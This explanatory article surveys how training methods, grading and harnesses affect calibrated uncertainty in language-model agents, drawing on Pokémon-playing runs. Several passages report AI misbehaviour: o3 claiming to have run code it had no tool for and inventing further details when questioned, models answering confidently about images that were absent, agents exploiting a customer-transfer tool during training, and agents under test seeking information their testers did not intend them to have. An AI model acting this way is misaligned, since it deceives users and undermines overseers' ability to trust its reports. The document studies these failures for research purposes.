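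They tested LProp with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four sets of questions, releasing the evidence in stages. LProp gave better answers than four existing methods in all eight combinations of model and question set, and used the fewest tokens. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.3 percentage points on maths with Qwen3-8B, well within the margin of error, to 12 points on maths with Mistral-7B. The comparison favours LProp somewhat, because they trained it on 512 to 4,096 questions for each test. Three of the four existing methods were designed only to estimate uncertainty, so the researchers added one chance to reconsider each answer.

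A second experiment changed what the first stage passed on. The table shows the share of correct answers with Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Before new evidence | Probabilities only | Short text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 70.9% | 78.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 65.2% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| MMLU maths | 89.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HotpotQA | 47.9% | 47.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% |

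Probabilities alone did worst, even for yes-or-no questions, where they cover every possible answer. In the four rooms, the probabilities are enough because the rooms are the hidden state and the opponent stays put. In a passage of text, a later part can depend on a detail that the probabilities leave out. Suppose the first part says that a bridge opened in 1930, the second says that it closed ten years later, and the question is whether it was open in 1945. The probability of "yes" after the first part doesn't include the opening date, which is needed to work out when the bridge closed.

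A text summary of at most 128 tokens came within 2 percentage points of LProp on all four sets. The summary is also easier to use, because people can read it and it can be given to any language model. A human teammate can't interpret LProp's numbers, and the method requires access to the model's internal activity and training for each model.

LProp also can't recover an answer that the first stage never listed. On HotpotQA, it corrected only 21 of 267 wrong answers. An agent that left the true room off its list would have the same problem, however much evidence it collected later.

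## What training with hidden answers does to expressed uncertainty

Training may be one reason agents sound overconfident. Developers often train a model to copy a teacher that has information the model will not have when it is used. That information leaves the teacher with little uncertainty to express, so the model can learn to sound confident without learning what justified the teacher's confidence.

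### Copying a teacher that sees the prize

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses two boxes to illustrate the problem. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. A teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A student model learns from records that show which box the teacher opened and what was inside, but not what the teacher knew.

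In these records, the teacher opens the left door half the time and always finds the prize. A student that only predicts what the teacher will do next can use both facts safely. But when the student plays, it picks a door at random and then treats the choice as if the informed teacher had made it. If it picks left, it calculates

P(prize left | chose left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model would be just as certain about the right door if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. It finds the prize in half its games, so stating 100% every time gives it an average Brier score of 0.5, worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50%.

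An action chosen without knowing where the prize is provides no evidence about where it is. Statisticians write such an action as do(left), to show that it came from outside the process that produced the records:

P(prize left | do(left)) = P(prize left) = ½.

The student can still learn from the result, since a frog behind the left door means the prize is on the right. But a developer can't tell from the records alone which formula to use, because certainty would be justified if a host had put the prize behind whichever door the player chose. The developer also needs to know what the teacher knew and when.

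The same thing can happen in text. A model that has written "the prize is on the left" may continue as if someone who knew where it was had written that. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even though the customer has corrected it twice.

Copying can also stop a student from gathering evidence. In the Tiger problem, where each sound comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time, a teacher that can see the tiger never needs to listen. A student that copies it opens a door at once and loses 45 points per game on average. If the student listened until it had heard two more sounds from one side than the other, it would gain about 4 points.

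### How self-distillation works

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information:

1. The student receives a problem, x, and writes an answer, y, one token at a time.
2. The teacher receives the same problem and some extra context, c, such as a worked solution. At each point in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

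Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, write the quantity to be minimised, called the loss, as

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) ).

Here π is the student's distribution, π̄ is the teacher's, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the method gives the student a signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer. It also doesn't need a larger model as a teacher.

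This kind of training avoids part of the problem with the two doors because the teacher responds to what the student wrote. If the student has written "left" and the prize is on the right, the teacher can favour a correction. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the loss measures the divergence in the other direction, from teacher to student, the best possible student matches the teacher's average behaviour across all possible hidden solutions. For the two doors, that average is 50% each, which is the correct belief. The paper therefore predicts that self-distillation can make a student less certain, contrary to the simple causal argument.

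But a student with the right average can still express too little doubt. Suppose there are only three replies: "it's on the left", "it's on the right" and "I'm not sure". The teacher gives 98% to the true reply and 1% to each of the others. A student that matches the teacher's average names each side 49.5% of the time and says "I'm not sure" 1% of the time. With the loss as Kim and colleagues write it, the student says "I'm not sure" about 5% of the time. Either way, it almost always makes a flat claim, and half of those claims are false. Its uncertainty would show only if someone asked the same question many times.

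*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students tested with only the question sometimes copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "the given solution". A game agent that picked up this habit could refer to a map it had never seen.

### Fewer doubts and worse answers

Kim and colleagues measured how seeing a solution changes what a model writes. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong but sometimes solved. They counted ten uncertainty markers in its answers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column below gives the marker count divided by the average answer length.

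| What the model saw | Correct | Average tokens | Markers per answer | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its exploratory reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the fall from 182.5 uncertainty markers to 8.8 came from shorter answers, but the model also used markers only a third as often per token. At the original rate, an answer of 1,873 tokens would have contained about 26 markers. A finished solution without the reasoning had little effect on how often the model expressed doubt, although it more than doubled the share of correct answers.

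Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. The table shows accuracy on four sets of competition-style maths problems, none of which the model saw in training.

| Test | Before training | After training on unguided answers | After training on guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
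| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

AIME has only 30 questions a year, and Robert and Qader note that two runs of the same model can differ by up to 15 points, so the small changes after unguided training mean little. The fall after guided training is much larger and appears in all four tests. Every training answer was correct, so a developer who checked only final answers would have found nothing wrong with the guided set.

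The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so they left out attempts, checks and intermediate steps as well as expressions of doubt. This comparison can't show which omission caused the harm.

Self-distillation on the student's own answers also reduced accuracy. On AIME 2024, the model lost about 41% of its original accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B lost 46% and Qwen3-8B lost 12%. Kim and colleagues also told the teacher to solve each problem from scratch and express as much uncertainty as possible. Its answers then contained an average of 31.4 uncertainty markers, up from 8.8, but the student's accuracy still fell substantially. Even when told to simulate ignorance, the teacher could not write as it would have without the solution.

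### Do missing doubts cause the errors?

To test the cause directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten markers during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no informed teacher. This training gives each token a score that makes it more or less likely in future. They capped the score for every marker at −0.5, so markers became less likely even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller than with self-distillation.

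This is evidence that suppressing these words can do harm. However, the penalty also discouraged parts of correct answers, which could disrupt reasoning in ways unrelated to doubt. Penalising ten equally common neutral words would help separate the two explanations.

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change. They found that informed teachers lowered the probability of markers such as "wait", "but" and "check", so they removed or reduced the training pressure wherever the student had used one. Marker use changed by about 1% or less, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

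The two results can both be right. Kim and colleagues added a strong penalty, while Zhang and colleagues removed a weaker one and left the teacher's influence on every other word in place. Zhang and colleagues' test also used single training runs of 100 steps on Qwen3-1.7B, so it could have missed a slow effect. Still, it shows that developers can't rely on exempting these words from the loss alone to restore doubt.

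The companion paper *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests how doubt might help. The researchers cut off failed answers partway through and inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer, even though the phrase didn't identify an error. The experiment used only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often the same phrase would make a correct attempt fail.

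The companion paper also shows why counting "wait" doesn't measure calibration. When reasoning models doubted a step without any visible error, their reasoning was wrong only 24.4% of the time on average. The doubts could still be reasonable, since a step with a roughly one in four chance of being wrong may be worth checking. But "wait" doesn't give a probability that can be compared with how often the model was right.

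A model could therefore use fewer uncertainty markers and become better calibrated, for example by no longer hedging on answers it reliably gets right. A tester would need to compare its stated probabilities with actual outcomes, both before and after training.

Kim and colleagues found that the average entropy of the DeepSeek model's next-token probabilities fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after self-distillation, so the model became more certain of its next word as well as expressing less doubt. Its confident wording may have accurately reflected its internal certainty, even though its answers were worse. But entropy also reflects choices between different wordings of the same idea, and it hardly changed for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode.

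### When an informed teacher helps

Kim and colleagues list other subjects in which self-distillation has produced shorter answers with fewer doubts and higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning: chemistry, physics, biology, materials science, tool use and programming. They suggest that the tests in these subjects repeat familiar kinds of problem. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the programming set uses the same 131 questions for training and testing.

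The researchers tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 maths questions. With up to 128 questions, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training questions and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On new AIME problems, accuracy fell most when the model had trained on the fewest questions. A game agent trained on a few levels might likewise play those levels quickly but fail to reconsider its approach in a new one.

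The gains may not come from the hidden solution. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a thinking-mode teacher while the student answered directly. When they tested the student in thinking mode, its accuracy had risen by 1.8 points with a teacher given no solution, 2.4 points with one given a full reasoning trace and 3.1 points with one given a polished solution. A teacher given a wrong answer, taken from another problem, still produced a gain of 1.7 points. The polished solution's advantage over no solution was no longer statistically clear after they corrected for six comparisons.

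Thinking mode gave the teacher an advantage even without a solution. When the student also used thinking mode during training, the gains became losses. However, this change also made the answers longer and left most of each answer outside the part used for training. Kim and colleagues mostly used the same mode for teacher and student, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

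Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that a teacher shown the solution can even produce a worse student than a teacher without it. This happened when the teacher used thinking mode and the student answered directly in both training and testing. Students whose teacher lacked the solution scored 1.4 points higher at 1.7 billion parameters, which could be chance, 15.2 points higher at 4 billion and 8.6 points higher at 8 billion. When Qiu and Agarwal tested the students in thinking mode, as Zhang and colleagues did for the figures above, the differences were small and mixed.

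Qiu and Agarwal also tested how much a solution helps the teacher. On maths problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times out of 12, seeing a solution raised its success rate from 1.1% to 64.2%. A solution also helped teachers finish a student's faulty attempt correctly. But when asked whether an unfinished attempt contained an error, teachers with the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. Counting unreadable replies as wrong lowered these figures. Still, a teacher can apparently produce the right answer without identifying the student's error, so it may never show the student which step to doubt. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that extra context can widen the difference between teacher and student without making the teacher more useful.

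The results for agents look better. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a list of the actions a stronger model had taken to complete each task. They combined self-distillation with a reward for completing the task. They also introduced π-Distill, which trains teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for acting too differently from the student. The table shows the share of tasks Qwen3-8B completed, using the best of three versions of π-Distill in each column. The model had no training on the airline tasks.

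| Training | Travel planning | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reward only | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Self-distillation with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill | 44.1% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

With self-distillation, the most detailed lists, which included the exact inputs to each tool, usually worked best. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in maths, where fuller solutions did more damage. One exception was Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, where the most detailed lists worked worst.

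The kind of hidden information may explain the difference. The stronger model had to look up the customer's details like any other agent, so its list of actions includes the steps that gather evidence, and a student that copies them learns to look things up. But a teacher that sees where the tiger is, or the full solution to a maths problem, can skip the evidence-gathering steps. The reward also corrects a student that copies confidently and fails. These explanations are untested. The comparison measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agents described their uncertainty more accurately.

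Exact tool inputs could still teach the student to guess, for example if they include an order number that it would have to look up. *Search-E1* (2026) limits this risk for search agents by showing the teacher the outline of the searches from another attempt at the same question, but not the evidence they returned or the final answer.

### Letting only the value estimator see

A game developer can use hidden state in training without making the agent imitate a player who can see it. Many training methods pair a policy, which chooses actions, with a value estimator, which predicts the game's outcome. In AlphaStar's training, only the value estimator received the opponent's observations.

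After each action a, the policy changes in proportion to

∇ log π(a | h) × [R − V(h, s)],

where h is the permitted history, s is the hidden state, R is the result and V is the estimator's prediction. The symbol ∇ log π(a | h) stands for the change in the model's parameters that would make the action more likely. If the result is better than predicted, the action becomes more likely, and if it is worse, less likely.

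Suppose a card player bets on a strong hand and loses because the opponent has a stronger one. An estimator given only the player's hand predicts a win, so training discourages the bet. If the estimator is also given the opponent's hand, it predicts the loss, and training leaves the policy almost unchanged. Over many games, both estimators would lead to the same policy, but luck affects each update much less when the estimator has both hands.

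The hidden state doesn't push the policy towards any action that its history can't justify. The policy chooses from h alone, so for any fixed s the average contribution of the prediction is

V(h, s) × Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = V(h, s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The result R still depends on the hidden state, but the policy can improve only by choosing actions that work well on average for everything its history leaves possible. In the Tiger problem, listening earns more than guessing, so the policy has a reason to listen. The informed teacher, which never listens, gives it none.

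This guarantee applies when R is the actual result of the game. Some methods save time by replacing R with the estimator's later predictions, and the estimator then needs the history as well as the hidden state. An estimator given only the tiger's location couldn't distinguish an agent that had heard two sounds from one that had heard none, even though the first is much more likely to open the safe door.

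An informed estimator also doesn't make the agent's statements accurate. If the only reward is for winning, the agent learns the same amount about playing whether it says "certainly in A" or "57% in A", and it learns little about reporting in either case.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Overconfidence can also come from how developers score answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Models trained or selected for high scores therefore learn to guess.

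They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. After a noise in the four rooms, naming A would lose 0.71 points on average, so the agent should abstain. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point and naming A gains 0.14, so it should answer.

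The usual grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't directly reward overconfident wording. "Probably A" and "certainly A" earn the same point if the grader checks only which room the agent named. A confidence threshold for answering doesn't fix this, because the agent still only chooses whether to answer and gets no extra credit for an accurate "57% in A".

Penaloza and colleagues removed the tool that let their customer-service agents transfer a customer to a human, because models consistently learned to exploit it during training. An agent should sometimes hand over a case it can't solve, but training has to reward that less than solving a case it can.

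### Rewarding an accurate probability

A developer can instead reward the stated probability itself. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and a confidence, q, and reward it with

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

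p² − (q − p)².

The model earns the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability. In the four-room example, after the noise, "A, 57%" earns 0.33 on average and "A, 100%" earns 0.14. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. They also report that ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

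If a developer used the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Counting correctness half as much as the Brier score would only partly fix this. Before any noise, naming a room that has a 25% chance of being right, and reporting 25% confidence, would earn −0.06 on average, while answering "on the moon" with 0% confidence would earn 0.

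Games suit this kind of training because the software stores the hidden state and can score a stated belief on every turn. The developer would need to choose turns that cover different kinds of evidence, since an agent scored mostly after noises could learn to say "57% in A" whatever it heard. The score also covers only the stated number, so separate tests would have to check whether the agent's wording and actions agree with it.

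## What has been observed in public play and deployed assistants

Since 2025, developers have livestreamed language models playing Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player doesn't know at first where important items are or how the caves connect. Agents in these public runs have several times acted on a false belief for days. Most controlled tests are too short to show this.

Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence* reports that David Hershey of Anthropic built the Claude stream and Joel Zhang, an independent software engineer, built the Gemini one. The independent streams later received some support from the AI companies. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a forum post from the time of the first Gemini run, warned that the two streams were not a rigorous benchmark, because the models played under different conditions and Zhang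 was still changing Gemini's harness during the run. Google then described the Gemini runs in a report on its own model, while fans wrote most of the accounts of Claude's runs. Google and the fans chose episodes they found striking, so their accounts show that a failure can happen but not how often.

### What came from the screen

According to the description by its developer, Zhang, archived as *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the harness took a screenshot, laid a grid over it and sent it to Gemini 2.5 Pro with facts from the game's memory. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), explains that the model struggled to read the Game Boy screen, so the harness had to supply the necessary information as text. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and the model played roughly as well. When this agent mentioned a tree, it had probably read about it in the text rather than seen it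 in the screenshot.

An agent can read the game's memory without gaining access to hidden state. Gemini's harness kept a map that showed a tile only after the agent had explored it, so the agent couldn't look up the far end of a cave. The map did label each explored tile as water, grass or another type, so the model didn't have to recognise the type itself.

In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the limit more precisely for a later set of experiments. Their basic harness supplies an image and a text map of the visible area. They write that the map comes from information a human could read off the screen, and that it contains no walkthrough, list of objectives or route-finding. This limits the agent to user-observable information, although software reads some of it for the agent. The leakage test would show whether the map contains only such information.

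Claude's harness seems to have gone beyond that limit in at least one place. Rock Tunnel is dark, and human players usually light it with a move called Flash. A viewer commenting on *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, a forum post about Claude's 2026 run, pointed out that the harness highlighted the tiles Claude could walk on even in the dark. Claude still spent time getting Flash.

The label "vision-only" doesn't reliably describe what a model receives. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 featured a vision-only run of *Pokémon FireRed*. The blog post *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* examined nine open-source harnesses and found that some advertised as seeing only the screen also read coordinates from the game's memory, and that in one, the screenshot never reached the model.

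Memory data can also leave out something a human would see. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory* reports that Gemini 3 Pro escaped a loop in *Pokémon Crystal* by spotting fallen boulders on the screen that were missing from the memory data. This is a second-hand account of one episode, but it shows why results from a test without images in one part of a game may not hold in another.

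### False beliefs in the notes

While playing *Pokémon Blue*, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced at several points that it needed an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in that game. In the remakes, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him Tea. In *Pokémon Blue* and the other original games, he wants a drink from a vending machine instead. The *Gemini 2.5* report says that the model spent many hours looking for Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

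The initial mistake is understandable because the model had read about both versions, but the failed searches should have weakened its belief. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the Tea exists, and that a thorough search would find it half the time if it did. Each failed search halves the odds that it exists. After five failures, the odds have fallen from 19:1 to 19:32, so the agent should be only about 37% sure.

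The harness may have made such a correction harder. It replaced the record of Gemini's actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. A summary can keep the goal "find the Tea" while dropping the failed searches that count against it. The report calls it "context poisoning" when misinformation about the game enters many parts of the agent's input, such as its goals and summaries. These errors often took a very long time to undo.

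Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same input, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations, but it didn't always catch them. The report lists this reviewer as one source of the fixations. *Research Notes* describes separate runs with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, in which a similar step helped on balance but occasionally repeated a false claim from the main conversation. A reviewer with access to the original screenshots or game records would be more likely to notice a false note.

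Claude has given a similar explanation of its own failures. *on getting unstuck* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when asked for its favourite moments of being stuck in the game, identified a common pattern of writing down a false belief and then acting as if it were true. This fits what viewers saw, but it is weak evidence. Unless someone gave Claude the record of the run, it may have been repeating published accounts.

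### Knowledge from another version

For Gemini's second run, Zhang told the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. This simulated ignorance was meant to prevent mistakes as well as to make the test fairer. The *Gemini 2.5* report says the instruction worked at least partly, because the model avoided several hallucinations from other games, but may have hurt performance in a few places where real knowledge of the game would have helped.

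The second run took 406.5 hours, compared with 813 for the first, but the whole improvement can't be attributed to the instruction. Zhang built and changed the harness during the first run, while the second used the finished version throughout and a newer preview of the model. With only one run of each kind, nobody can separate these effects from luck.

Claude made a mistake like the one about the Tea even with the correct information on the screen. While looking for a city's Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, Opus 4.7 walked past a building labelled "Poké" and called it a shop because its roof was blue. According to *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, every Claude model makes this mistake at first in that city, because later games give shops blue roofs and Pokémon Centers red ones. Opus 4.7 corrected itself when it saw the building labelled "Mart" and compared it with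 a saved screenshot.

Outside knowledge also helped the models. According to the same post, the first Gemini run got further than an early Claude because Gemini had memorised that the player must cut down a tree to leave one city. Later Claude models, it says, recalled the approximate locations of exits and important items, such as the Secret Key on the fifth floor of a building called Silph Co. But Google's account places the Secret Key in the Pokémon Mansion and the Card Key in Silph Co. Either Claude or the post's writer mixed up the keys, and the post doesn't include the transcript that would show which.

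### The runs of 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, more than a year after the stream began. Its two predecessors had failed in different ways. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co., more than in the whole run up to that point, because it kept missing the Card Key on the floor or dismissing it as an unimportant character. The harness had marked the key with a small text label. In the Pokémon Mansion, which took another 112,000 steps, Opus 4.5 repeatedly wrote mistakes into its notes.

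Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps but spent months there. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches, and according to the post, the model couldn't see the switches. A viewer disagreed in the comments, recalling that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as an item or a decoration. The viewer also recalled that the model once recorded what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the viewer is right, better vision alone would not have solved the problem.

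Opus 4.7 could see the switches and made better use of its notes about them. Its harness also gave it new tools for zooming in on part of the screen and saving screenshots. Zooming can make small details easier for a model to pick out, though it adds no information. The harness now let the model press more buttons in one step, so the step counts are hard to compare with those of earlier runs. Other changes made the task harder, such as removing a second Claude that had criticised the first one's play. By chance, the model had also thrown away the item that teaches Dig. Earlier Claudes had used this move to leave caves when they got stuck, which reset the puzzles. No one has reported running the older models in the new harness, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the model.

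Gemini's harness changed too. Zhang first replaced his hand-written specialist agents with general tools, which the model used to build its own helpers. About two months before Claude's win, according to the same post, Gemini finished *Blue* without the minimap or the ready-made data on where it could walk, though it could still write programs to plan routes.

Karten and colleagues automated this process. At regular intervals, a model reads the recent play, looks for signs of failure, and rewrites the agent's instructions, tools and memory. In *Pokémon Emerald*, the typical Gemini 3 Pro run reached all 31 milestones for about $130 with this system, while the typical run with the basic harness reached 98% of them for $215. Flash-Lite, the smallest model, reached 20% of the milestones with the basic harness but only 3% to 13% with the self-editing versions. A weak model therefore can't be relied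 on to improve its own harness, but the experiment changed instructions, tools and memory together, so it doesn't show whether bad notes caused the decline.

In September 2026, a model called Jev played Pokémon Red without the screen as input, picking from a list of choices instead. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports the developer's claim that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. Whatever software wrote the list had already selected the relevant facts and options, and finding those had been much of the difficulty for Claude and Gemini.

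### Claims to have looked, run or checked

During one run, Claude announced on its stream, "Wait! I see it now!", and gave the coordinates of an opening in a wall. If the screenshot showed an unbroken wall, Claude made a wrong inference from something it had received. If the harness had sent no screenshot, Claude invented the observation. An invented observation is a claim to have seen, run or checked something that does not appear in the agent's observation history. Someone could tell which happened by checking the harness's log.

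By this definition, most of the Pokémon failures were wrong inferences. The Pokémon Center and the switch were both on the screen. Gemini's belief in the Tea came from its training, and it would count as an invented observation only if the agent had claimed to have seen the Tea in the game. The simulated customer did invent an action, because it claimed to have turned off airplane mode without calling the function.

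Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* reports that the model often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned the results, it sometimes invented further details, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the program. The researchers used people and automated agents to search for such cases, so their examples don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They suggested that one cause might be that the model's earlier reasoning is removed from its input. When a user asks how it got an answer, the model can no longer see that reasoning and may make up a plausible account.

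When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from questions about charts. The models should have said that the image was missing, but o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9% of the time. Because there was no image to misread, the test largely separates invented observations from errors of vision. Some answers may have been guesses based on the wording of the question, but a user would reasonably assume that the model had looked at a chart.

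OpenAI also measured deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. It counted responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, a broader category than invented observations. The rate was 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. If each of 50 replies in a long game independently had a 2.1% chance of containing such a misrepresentation, about 65% of games would have at least one. OpenAI was comparing its own models, and because both date from 2025, these figures shouldn't be used as rates for current models.

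METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2026 that some agents under test had sought information their testers didn't intend them to have.

### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user and to be clear about which actions they did and didn't take. Inventing an observation would violate both documents. They set standards for behaviour and are not evidence that the models meet them.

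The 2025 Model Spec also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. An agent can't use this ranking alone to decide whether to say "probably A" or "certainly A" after the noise in the four rooms. Hedging loses something in the four games out of seven when A is right and saves something in the other three. It is therefore the better choice only if the amount it saves when A is wrong is more than 4/3 of the amount it loses when A is right. A proper scoring rule provides these amounts, which the ranking omits.

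Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both allow role-play. The constitution says that "honesty norms govern sincere assertions", so Claude can play a villain who falsely denies a crime. It also lets Claude decline to share information, including a developer's confidential instructions, but asks it to "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone". The Model Spec similarly tells a model not to mislead the user about why it is refusing, and says it should avoid signalling whether a particular piece of confidential information is present.

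### A game master asked about a secret

Suppose a model runs an adventure game and its prompt describes a hidden door in the cellar, with an instruction not to reveal it. The player asks, "Is there a secret door here?"

When a player's character searches a room for a hidden door, the game's rules determine what the narrator should answer. After a failed search, "You find nothing" is true whether or not there is a door. If there is one, "There is no door" would be false, and the player would have no reason to treat it as part of the fiction, because players rely on the narrator to describe the world accurately. A butler in the story could make the same false statement, since players expect that characters may lie.

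If the player steps outside the story and asks what the model's instructions say about the cellar, the model can honestly decline to answer, as with a guess at a secret word. But it must also decline when the cellar has no door, because even occasional lapses make a refusal evidence of a door. Suppose one cellar in ten has a door. If the model truthfully says there is no door in half of the cellars without one and declines in every other case, a refusal raises the player's belief in a door from 10% to 18%.

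The wording of a refusal also matters. "I can't tell you where it is" confirms that the door exists, and if the prompt doesn't mention a door, the reply falsely implies that the model has information about one. "I don't discuss what is hidden in a room, whether or not anything is" is accurate with or without a door in the prompt.

If a player asks only whether the game contains secrets, the model can usually say yes, because players expect secrets in an adventure game and the answer doesn't point to any particular room. But if the model is making up a cellar as it goes, with nothing about it in the prompt or its notes, a better answer is that it hasn't decided what is there. The player can then judge whether the cellar is worth searching.
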